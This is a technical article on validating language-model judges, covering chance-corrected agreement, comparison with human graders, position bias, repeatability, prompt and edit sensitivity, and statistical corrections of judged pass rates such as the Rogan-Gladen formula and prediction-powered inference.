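In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Qwen2.5-14B judged more accurately than the 72B model on all three data sets, for example by 62.4% to 58.0% on MATH. The study did not test whether self-preference caused this gap, but that is unlikely. The 72B model was the best solver among the candidates, so when one of its answers was paired with another model's and only one was correct, the correct answer was usually its own. Favouring its own answers would therefore have made its judgments right more often than wrong.

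Self-preference also can't explain why a smaller judge sometimes beats a larger one when neither wrote the answers. In JudgeBoard, Qwen3-4B beat the 8B model at judging MATH answers written by GPT-4o-mini, and in SAGE, Haiku 5.5 beat Sonnet 5.5 at judging students' work.

JudgeBench comes closest to the situation in the table, because GPT-4o wrote the answers that both it and GPT-4o-mini graded. GPT-4o may have had trouble spotting its own mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini's small lead in the test by Norman and colleagues could easily be chance. Qwen3-4B's much larger lead over Qwen3-8B on GSM-Plus, in SLMJury, would be a better case to examine. Scoring the two candidates' answers separately would show whether that lead depends on which one wrote them.

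## Which checks should a judge pass before its scores are used?

A judge should agree with gold labels well beyond chance, and with people about as closely as people agree with each other. It should give the same verdict when it grades the same answer again. The order of the answers and the wording of the prompt should have little effect on its verdicts. Its grade should fall when an edit makes an answer worse and stay the same when an edit changes only the answer's appearance.

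Passing one check is weak evidence that a judge will pass the others. In a large 2026 test, Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it judged the same pair again, but on more than a third of hard pairs its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats reliability as several properties: accuracy, resistance to bias, independence from other judges' errors, and a procedure that outsiders can audit.

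### Agreement with gold labels, corrected for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of the answers, and the gold labels mark a share g as correct. If the verdicts had nothing to do with the labels, both would be "correct" on a share ag of the answers and both "incorrect" on a share (1 − a)(1 − g). Chance agreement is the sum:

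p_e = ag + (1 − a)(1 − g).

If p_o is the observed agreement, the judge has gained p_o − p_e over chance out of a possible 1 − p_e. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. With more than two grades, p_e has one term for each grade.

The next table works through two invented cases, each with 100 answers.

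| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 45 of 50 | 85 of 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 45 of 50 | 5 of 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but the second judge misses half of the wrong answers. Kappa is lower for the second judge, but it also depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers. A judge that is right on 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones has a kappa of 0.80 on the balanced set and only 0.59 on the skewed one. Kappas from test sets with different mixes are therefore not comparable, and should be reported with the true positive and true negative rates.

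*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026), a study of how language models write code for predictive models, provides an extreme case. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response described its own code accurately. It agreed with a researcher's hand grades on 102 of 105 responses, but kappa was 0.000. The judge had called every response accurate, so it missed all three inaccurate ones and did no better than a program that always prints "accurate". On another question, whether the code estimated the intended quantity, the judge agreed on 104 of 105 responses, with a kappa of 0.947. That kappa implies that about a tenth of the responses had the rarer label, which made this question a better test of whether the judge could tell the two labels apart.

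A judge that catches half of all inaccurate descriptions would still miss three in a row one time in eight, so a kappa of zero here does not prove that the judge can't spot them. On a second sample of 45 responses, which included deliberately difficult cases, the judge agreed on 43, for a kappa of 0.646. Zhang and Coston kept the judge and recommend reading the disagreements alongside the agreement statistics. When a test has few wrong answers, the practical remedy is to add more.

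### The largest test of judges, and its headline claim

Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine developers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench labelled with people's preferences, the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, each with one objectively correct answer, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

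Their main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, so "85% agreement" amounts to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at one third because there are three possible labels (the first answer, the second, or a tie). But chance agreement of one third cannot explain a gap this large, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.775. Even with two equally common labels, which would raise chance agreement to one half, kappa would be 0.70.

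Ties probably explain most of the difference. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose people call 18 of 100 pairs a tie and the judge never does. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the other 82 pairs, it agrees on 69.7% of all 100. Chance agreement is 41%, so kappa is (0.697 − 0.41) / 0.59, or 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost exactly these results, with 84.8% agreement and a kappa of 0.489. The correction for chance would account for about 15 points of its 36-point gap, and the ties for the other 21.

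RewardBench, which has no human ties, supports this explanation. With two balanced labels, kappa should be about twice the agreement minus one, so GPT-4o's agreement of 88.3% should give about 0.77, which is close to the published 0.745. The fit is worse on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 96.4% would give about 0.93 on balanced labels, but the published kappa is 0.841. Agreement and kappa may cover different items there as well, perhaps because the judge declared some ties.

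Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but the worked cases above show that balanced labels lower it. Their advice to report kappa is still sound, though the gap between kappa and raw agreement means very little unless both are calculated on the same items.

RewardBench also shows how the order of responses can make kappa useless. The usual loading program puts every preferred response first, so the gold label never varies and every judge's kappa is zero. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, the kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

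The judges' ranking depended heavily on the benchmark. Eleven of the 21 moved by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge in the top three on all three benchmarks. (The paper says the same of Claude Opus 4.6, but by its published kappa it was fourth on RewardBench.)

Some of this movement is noise, because the 21 MT-Bench kappas are close together. They range from 0.376 to 0.511, with neighbours less than 0.01 apart on average, and each has a standard error of at least 0.016. Ties also affect the rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people slightly more often than Llama 3.3 70B (84.3% against 84.1%), yet it ranked eight places lower by kappa. The JudgeBench kappas range more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875, so Llama's poor result there is much harder to dismiss.

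### Agreement between people

A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and people may be excellent or poor, depending on how well people agree with each other on the same answers. The judge fails this check if its agreement with people is clearly lower than their agreement with each other, when both are calculated on the same items with the same measure.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had three trained people score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Agreement between pairs of scorers averaged a kappa of 0.801. They then put 54 judges through two tests. In the first, a judge's scores had to correlate with the average human score at 0.80 or higher, and 36 passed. A consistently harsh judge can pass this test. In one of their illustrations, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

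The second test compares the judge's average kappa with people to the kappas between people:

z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human,

where μ is the average of the human kappas and σ their standard deviation. A judge with z between −1 and 1 counts as human-like. Twenty-three judges met this standard and four scored above it. The limits are imprecise, since σ comes from just three pairs of people. The published z-scores also imply a human average near 0.78 instead of 0.801, so it is safer to compare the kappas directly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.798 and its 405-billion-parameter sibling 0.790, which is a size reversal but too small to rank them.

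A more careful method tests whether the judge could replace one of the human graders. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, leave out each grader in turn and check whether the judge or that grader agrees better with the remaining graders. Suppose Ann fails a proof that Ben, Cleo and the judge all pass. When Ann is left out, the judge does better because it agrees with both Ben and Cleo, while Ann agrees with neither. When Ben is left out, he and the judge draw, since both agree with Cleo but not with Ann.

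Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person left out, and ρ_human the share on which that person does at least as well as the judge. Draws count toward both. The judge beats that grader if

ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 against crowd workers, 0.15 against skilled graders and 0.2 against experts. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the graders.

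The test needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 items, or 100 to 150 with the strictest allowance. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten data sets, none of them mathematical. With a basic prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Adding four graded examples to the prompt helped two models pass on SummEval, but asking for step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases. In another case of a smaller model doing better than a larger one, GPT-4o-mini passed on images of skin lesions and GPT-4o did not.

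Under the allowance for experts, a judge tested on enough items could do worse than an expert on 25% of them, do better on only 10%, and still pass. That may be acceptable for a research project but not for an exam. The test can also give misleading results when grades are skewed. On SummEval, Mistral 7B had the highest average ρ_judge of the six models (0.62), although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the skew and offer a modified test for such data.

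The original test requires several people to grade the same items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples human grades, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed in about half of the settings tried.

Two graders can give a proof different marks without either being wrong. If the proof skips a routine step, for example, 6 and 7 points out of 7 may both be reasonable. If each grader has to choose one mark, a judge that gives the other is penalized for a defensible grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several acceptable ratings. One way to allow for them is to ask graders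 for every mark they would accept, and to count the judge as wrong only if its mark is outside that set. This is often necessary when proofs are graded for partial credit, but seldom when only final answers are checked.

### Repeated runs and swapped answers

To test repeatability, the evaluator runs the judge several times on identical input. Caching must be off, or the service may return a stored reply and make the judge look perfectly stable. The judge fails if its verdicts change often enough to affect the comparison it is being used for. Repeatability depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the output. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. A judge that will run at its default temperature should therefore be tested at that temperature.

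Norman and colleagues ran each item three to five times at temperature 0. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but can compare more than two runs. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha on MT-Bench (0.992) but the third-lowest kappa on JudgeBench (0.289) and was making the same mistakes every time. High repeatability therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since one that accepts every answer would be even more repeatable.

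Swapping the two answers exposes one source of these stable mistakes. A judge fails this check if its choice changes with the order. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the first answer, when every pair appears in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias of the 21 judges, 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 but a bias of 0.125. High repeatability and bias are compatible, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, though the paper calls this pattern the "consistency–bias paradox".

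The share of verdicts that change after a swap is easier to interpret than the bias figure.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
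| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

MiniMax M2.7 has almost no position bias, but it changes nearly as many verdicts on MT-Bench as Qwen 3 8B when the answers are swapped. Its changes go in both directions, so they cancel out in the bias figure. GPT-5.4-mini also has less bias than GPT-5.4 but changes more verdicts, so an evaluator who looked only at bias would wrongly favour the smaller model. Some of these verdicts would also have changed in a rerun with the answers in the same order, so an evaluator needs both the swap check and the rerun check.

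The published bias figures also do not quite fit their definition. Without ties, only pairs whose verdict changes can contribute to the bias, so Qwen 3 8B, which changes 18.9% of its verdicts, can have a bias of at most 0.095. Its published figure is twice that, possibly because of ties or a different formula.

When a judge grades a single answer against a reference answer, the order of the two in the prompt can still be swapped. Han and colleagues had each judge grade every answer twice, once with the reference first and once with the candidate's answer first, and averaged the two scores.

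Norman and colleagues condense their results into a five-step "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol":

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0 with caching off, and report its repeatability.
4. Test on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
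5. If repeatability exceeds 0.95, make sure that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol takes few resources to run and would catch many bad judges. Its fifth step adds little once the second and third are done. A bias limit should apply to unstable judges too. The protocol does not require a comparison with human agreement, and it does not test reworded prompts or edited answers. Norman and colleagues found that answer length hardly affected the verdict (a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges), but they used a single prompt for all their comparisons, so this finding may not hold for other prompts.

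### Reworded prompts and different scales

To test sensitivity to wording, an evaluator can write several prompts that ask for the same standard in different words and run them all on the same answers. The judge fails if rewording the prompt changes clearly more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt does. A comparison of two sibling models fails if their order depends on which version of the prompt the evaluator used. Adding a sentence that demands strictness, as Vals AI tried on SAGE, changes the standard itself, so it doesn't test sensitivity to wording.

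Longer and more elaborate prompts do not reliably help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of prompting a judge on four expert-graded tests covering school essays, biology and harmful requests. The more complex methods had a model rewrite the rubric, split it into smaller weighted criteria, or tune the prompt automatically on synthetic examples. The simplest method, putting the whole rubric in one prompt, did best overall, and splitting the rubric did consistently worse.

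The report's main figure is a reduction in average error of 9 to 25 percentage points, which it credits to the single rubric. But the reduction is relative to weaker judges, such as GPT-4.1 nano and two Prometheus models, which used the same single-rubric prompts, so it measures the benefit of a better model rather than a simpler prompt. The report also found the best judge about as accurate as non-experts, based on three people per test. Dev and colleagues sensibly advise validating a judge against experts in the subject before relying on it.

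The numerical scale is also part of the prompt. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one side is consistently harsher. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

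These differences are too small to make 0–5 a general rule, and the 0–10 scale did best on the MT-Bench items. The judges' consistency with themselves varied more. Each judge's scores on the three scales should have matched after being rescaled to a common range. They matched closely for well-defined tasks, such as rating how similar two sentences are (0.94 on average), but less well for open-ended MT-Bench answers (0.74, and only 0.48 for Mistral 7B). None of the tasks was primarily mathematical, but marking a final answer right or wrong probably resembles the well-defined tasks, while giving partial credit for a proof probably resembles the open-ended ones.

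Li and colleagues also show that pooling tasks can hide low reliability on some of them. The panel of models had a reliability of 0.944 on the 0–5 scale across all 150 items, but only 0.632 on the 25 MT-Bench items and 0.573 on the 25 summaries. The human panel stayed at 0.90 or above on both. An evaluator should therefore report reliability separately for each kind of task.

### Edits that should or should not change the grade

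Controlled edits test what a judge responds to. The evaluator takes an answer whose grade is known, changes one thing, and has the judge grade it again. The table shows this method applied to a correct solution of the bookstore problem, whose answer is $280.

| Edit | Should the grade change? | A failure suggests that the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Add blank lines between the steps | No | reacts to layout |
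| Write "280.00 dollars" instead of "$280" | No | does not recognise equal answers |
| Explain each step at greater length | No | rewards or punishes length |
| Add the history books before the novels | No | expects the reference's own method |
| Replace the final $280 with $295 and leave the steps alone | Yes | reads the argument but not the answer |
| Make 3 × $30 equal $95 and carry the error through to $285 | Yes | does not check the answer against the reference or its own sum |

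*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, presents software that makes such edits automatically. A language model rewrites each answer to reverse its correct grade, change its layout, paraphrase it, or change its length. Another model checks the result, and a person can review it. The software also submits unedited copies to measure how consistently a judge grades the same answer. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on school essays and two sets of responses to harmful requests, with about 10 to 15 items per test. None of the four judges was reliable across all the tests.

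The table gives the average share of grades, over the four judges, that matched the expected grade.

| Test | Essays, scored 1–6 | HarmBench (harmful requests) | FORTRESS (security risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copies | 38% | 68% | 83% |
| Three layout edits | 35–53% | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 58% |
| Reversed grade | – | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording, but their results do not support this well. On the essays, the judges gave the expected grade to only 38% of the unedited copies, so the low figures for layout edits are no worse than the baseline. On FORTRESS, paraphrases disturbed the judges more than layout edits did. Part of the problem is that the measure compares each grade with the expected one. A judge that always gives 3 points to an essay whose expected grade is 4 fails every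 layout test, even though the layout had no effect on it.

A better measure is the share of the judge's own grades that change when answers are edited, minus the share that change on unedited copies. If a judge changes 12% of its grades after a layout edit and 10% without any edit, the layout accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

Edits that reverse the correct grade avoid this problem because the judge has to reach the new grade. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the new grade in only half of the cases, which is a serious failure if it holds up in a larger sample. The planted errors in the olympiad study by Ospanov and colleagues serve the same purpose for judges of mathematics.

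The software can also edit the record of an AI agent's actions so that the agent appears to break a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 such violations, and the other three judges, including the much cheaper Llama 4 Maverick, each caught 14. A difference of three violations is too small to establish which judge is better. Dev and colleagues take results like this as a sign that cheaper judges can match expensive ones, which may be true.

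## How many human labels are needed, and how are judged scores corrected?

By labelling about 200 correct and 200 wrong answers by hand, evaluators can usually measure a judge's true positive and true negative rates to within 3 to 7 percentage points. They can then use these two rates to correct the pass rates the judge reports. But the two rates can differ depending on which model is being graded, so each model may need its own labels. And if the judge is no more accurate than the model being graded, no unbiased correction based on random labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

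### Building the labelled set

The labelled answers should be a random sample of the answers the judge will grade, because the judge's error rates depend on the candidates and the problems. But if a candidate is right 90% of the time, an evaluator has to label about 2,000 random answers to find 200 wrong ones. Planting errors in correct answers takes less work, but planted errors may be easier or harder for the judge to spot than real ones.

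A better way to save labels is to concentrate them where mistakes are likely and then adjust for the uneven sampling. Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, a study of compressed language models answering financial questions, many of which require calculation. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, graded the same 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all of these, plus 252 of the 2,748 answers on which the judges agreed, without seeing the verdicts or knowing which model had written each answer.

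Each labelled agreement counts as about 11 answers (2,748 / 252), and each labelled disagreement counts as one. With these weights, DeepSeek matched the human label on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%. A plain average over the 504 labels would have given DeepSeek about 76%, because half of those labels are for disagreements, where one of the two judges is always wrong.

It was worth labelling the answers on which the two judges agreed. The published percentages imply that both judges were wrong on about 150 of the 3,000 answers, and labelling only the disagreements would have missed all of these errors. By comparison, only DeepSeek was wrong on about 105 answers. Using Claude instead of DeepSeek as the judge raised the candidates' scores by 4 to 15 points.

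Ye and colleagues had only one labeller, so their labels may contain unnoticed mistakes. Ideally, two people label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, the candidate's name or each other's label, and a third person settles disagreements. Asking a single labeller how sure they are is a poor substitute. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the labeller reported high confidence in 199 of 200 labels, so the confidence ratings barely helped identify doubtful labels. The 200 labels were also too few for reliable estimates in each category of question.

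The choice of labellers can greatly change a judge's measured agreement with humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The scores correlated at 0.55 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.04 with those of five crowdworkers. The experts had seen one another's ratings and reconsidered their own, so the procedure may explain part of the difference.

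The evaluator should divide the labelled set in two, using one part to choose the judge and improve its prompt, and the other to measure the final judge's accuracy and correct its scores. If the same labels are used for both, the judge will look more accurate than it is and the correction will be too small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that evaluation tools rarely keep the two parts separate.

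### How precise are the two rates?

If an evaluator measures a rate r on m labelled answers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m). For the TPR, m is the number of correct answers, and for the TNR it is the number of wrong ones. An evaluator with 500 labelled answers, 450 of them correct, therefore measures the TNR on only 50.

| Labels per class | Margin for a TPR of 95% | Margin for a TNR of 80% | Margin for a rate of 50% (the widest) |
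|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±6.0 points | ±11.1 | ±13.9 |
| 200 | ±3.0 | ±5.5 | ±6.9 |
| 500 | ±1.9 | ±3.5 | ±4.4 |

Fifty labels per class can be enough to identify a very bad judge, but they leave the TNR estimate too uncertain for most corrections. Comparing two judges that differ by a few points requires far more labels, according to the earlier sample-size formula for paired comparisons.

The approximation fails for small samples and rates close to 100%. If a judge accepts all 50 correct answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a judge with a true TPR of 95% would do this about 8% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by adding one right and one wrong verdict to each count before calculating the interval.

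### Correcting a pass rate

As noted earlier, if a candidate's true pass rate is x, then

observed rate = TPR·x + (1 − TNR)·(1 − x) = (1 − TNR) + (TPR + TNR − 1)·x.

Solving for x gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. If a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80 accepts 60% of a candidate's answers, the estimated share of correct answers is 0.40 / 0.75, or 53.3%. Among 1,000 answers, that would mean 533 are correct and 467 are wrong. The judge would accept about 507 of the correct answers and 93 of the wrong ones, for a total of 600, which matches the 60% acceptance rate.

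This judge's raw score overstates true pass rates below 80% and understates those above it, because a stronger candidate produces more correct answers for the judge to wrongly reject and fewer wrong answers for it to wrongly accept.

The corrected figure has three sources of uncertainty: the sample of graded answers, the TPR and the TNR. If the judge grades n answers and accepts a share p of them, and people have labelled m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers in a separate set, the standard error is approximately

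√[ p(1 − p)/n + x²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − x)²·TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ ] / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Here are the results for the same judge and 1,000 graded answers.

| Labels | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 60.0% | ±3.0 points |
| 50 per class | 53.3% | ±9.1 |
| 200 per class | 53.3% | ±5.7 |
| 500 per class | 53.3% | ±4.8 |
| Both rates known exactly | 53.3% | ±4.0 |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, 57% to 63%, but that interval misses the true rate. Grading more answers would only narrow it around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 and found that the raw score's 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

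Splitting the labels unevenly between wrong and correct answers can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the best split from a pilot with about ten labels per class. In this example, the best split of 400 labels is about 247 wrong answers and 153 correct ones, but the margin is still ±5.7 points, so an even split is good enough.

### When the formula breaks down

The formula divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J, so it magnifies errors when the judge is weak. When J is 0.2, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the estimate. When J is zero, the formula is undefined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites research on disease screening in which the corrected figure could have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

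The estimate can also be impossible. A judge with a TNR of 0.80 should accept at least 20% of any set of answers. If it accepts only 15%, the formula gives a true pass rate of −6.7%. Evaluators usually replace this with zero, but they should also check whether the sample is too small or the judge's rates have changed.

Mistakes in the human labels distort both rates, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not fix this. This form of the formula also requires a verdict of correct or incorrect, so it cannot adjust proof marks from 0 to 7. Lee and colleagues describe an extension to more than two grades.

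### One correction cannot serve every candidate

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the candidate's answers. In the invented example below, the judge has a TPR of 0.95 for both candidates but misses more of one candidate's mistakes.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 50% | 48% |
| Judge's TNR on its answers | 0.90 | 0.70 |
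| Observed pass rate | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Corrected with a shared TNR of 0.80 | 43.3% | 54.9% |
| Corrected with its own TNR | 50% | 48% |

The worse candidate appears to lead by 8.7 points. A shared correction cannot restore the order, because it applies the same increasing function to both scores. It divides the gap by 0.75, which widens the false lead to 11.6 points. Real differences between candidates can be larger than this, as they were for Qwen2.5-72B in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

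Fiedler found such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, the judge, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Separate corrections for Gemma and Qwen put Gemma 0.2 points behind, but the interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

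Fiedler recommends estimating J for each candidate and checking whether the difference could be zero before using the same correction for all of them. In biology, the 95% interval for the difference was 0.13 to 0.46, which excludes zero and is a clear sign against sharing a correction. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two candidates were almost exactly equal. A small difference in J is therefore necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction safely.

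Error rates can also vary within one candidate's answers, for example between easy and hard problems. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can estimate separate rates for different groups of answers, but each group then needs its own labels.

### Fourteen judges that accepted too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to correct the scores of many candidate models with a single set of error rates for each judge. Their study, from the National University of Singapore, used 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same models judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human labels already existed for one model's feedback, and labelling the feedback from five others took about 200 person-hours.

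Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At exactly those rates, a judge would pass 75% of the outputs from a candidate that was always wrong and 96% from one that was always right. The correction formula would have to stretch this 21-point range almost fivefold to cover 0% to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Its d′ is about 1.1, the same as for a judge with rates of 96% and 25%, so it was probably stricter but no better at telling valid from invalid feedback.

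Voting helped once the researchers dealt with missing verdicts. About 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, and with these gaps a majority vote misstated one candidate's pass rate by 14.8 points. Repairing most of the gaps reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8 points.

Jain and colleagues then fitted all the pass rates and error rates together. For candidate i and judge j, the model is

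observed rateᵢⱼ = gᵢ·TPRⱼ + (1 − gᵢ)·(1 − TNRⱼ),

where gᵢ is the candidate's true pass rate. Fourteen candidates and fourteen judges give 196 observed rates, from which a program estimates 14 pass rates and 28 error rates. It also penalises estimates that depart from the values known from human labels. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one labelled candidate, the method matched the best vote, and with five the error fell to 1.2 points.

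The last figure, 1.2 points, is weaker evidence than it seems. With five of the six candidates labelled, only one remains for testing, so the 1.2 points is an average of errors on single candidates, whereas the vote's 2.8 points is its largest error across all six. The candidates were also similar, with five of the six true pass rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each candidate's rate equalled the average of the other five would have given a mean error of 2.3 points. The regression did better, but the study is a weak test of the regression's main assumption, that a judge's error rates are the same for every candidate. The team's project page, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, offers the data and code for other researchers to test it further.

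### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not assume that error rates carry over between candidates. People label a random sample of one candidate's answers, and the judge grades both these and the remaining answers. Then

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers).

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the unlabelled answers. On the labelled answers, it accepts 61% and people accept 54%, so its rate is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 53%. The same calculation works for marks with partial credit.

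A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled answers − its pass rate on labelled answers).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so with enough labels a useless judge does little harm. With few labels, λ is uncertain. Arawjo's software, evalstats, gives no results for fewer than 15 labels. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2.

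PPI++ is usually more precise than the correction formula. The judge from the earlier example can illustrate this, with a random sample of 400 labelled answers and 1,000 further verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.9 points |
| Correction formula | ±5.8 |
| PPI++ | ±3.7 |

The formula gives a worse estimate here than the human labels alone. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not as direct evidence of the candidate's pass rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the formula.

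The formula is better than PPI when the labelled set has a different share of correct answers from the answers to be graded. Suppose 90% of the answers in the labelled set are correct and the judge accepts 87.5% of the set. PPI adds the 2.5-point difference to the observed 60% and gives 62.5%, although the true rate is 53.3%. The formula still gives 53.3%, provided the judge's TPR and TNR are the same in both sets. A labelled set with extra wrong answers therefore suits the formula, while PPI needs a random sample or weights like those of Ye and colleagues.

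In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma clearly ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points (5.9 to 23.7) instead of 4.8. Doubling the labels barely changed the estimate. With such a weak judge, the method relies almost entirely on the labels, so the labelled questions may have been unusually favourable to Gemma. A second judge gave nearly the same result, which supports this explanation.

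Judged scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo found that for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false significant result was highest when agreement was almost perfect. This is presumably because such a judge has little random error, so even a small bias can look significant.

### How many labels can a judge save?

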